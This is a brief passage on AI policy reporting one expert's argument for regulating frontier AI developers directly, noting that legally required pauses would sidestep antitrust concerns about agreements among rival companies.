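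One of the Chamber's experts would rather regulate frontier developers directly, because the major ones have shown they lack the incentive to keep their models safe. Regulation would also remove the antitrust problem, since a company that pauses because the law requires it has made no agreement with its rivals.
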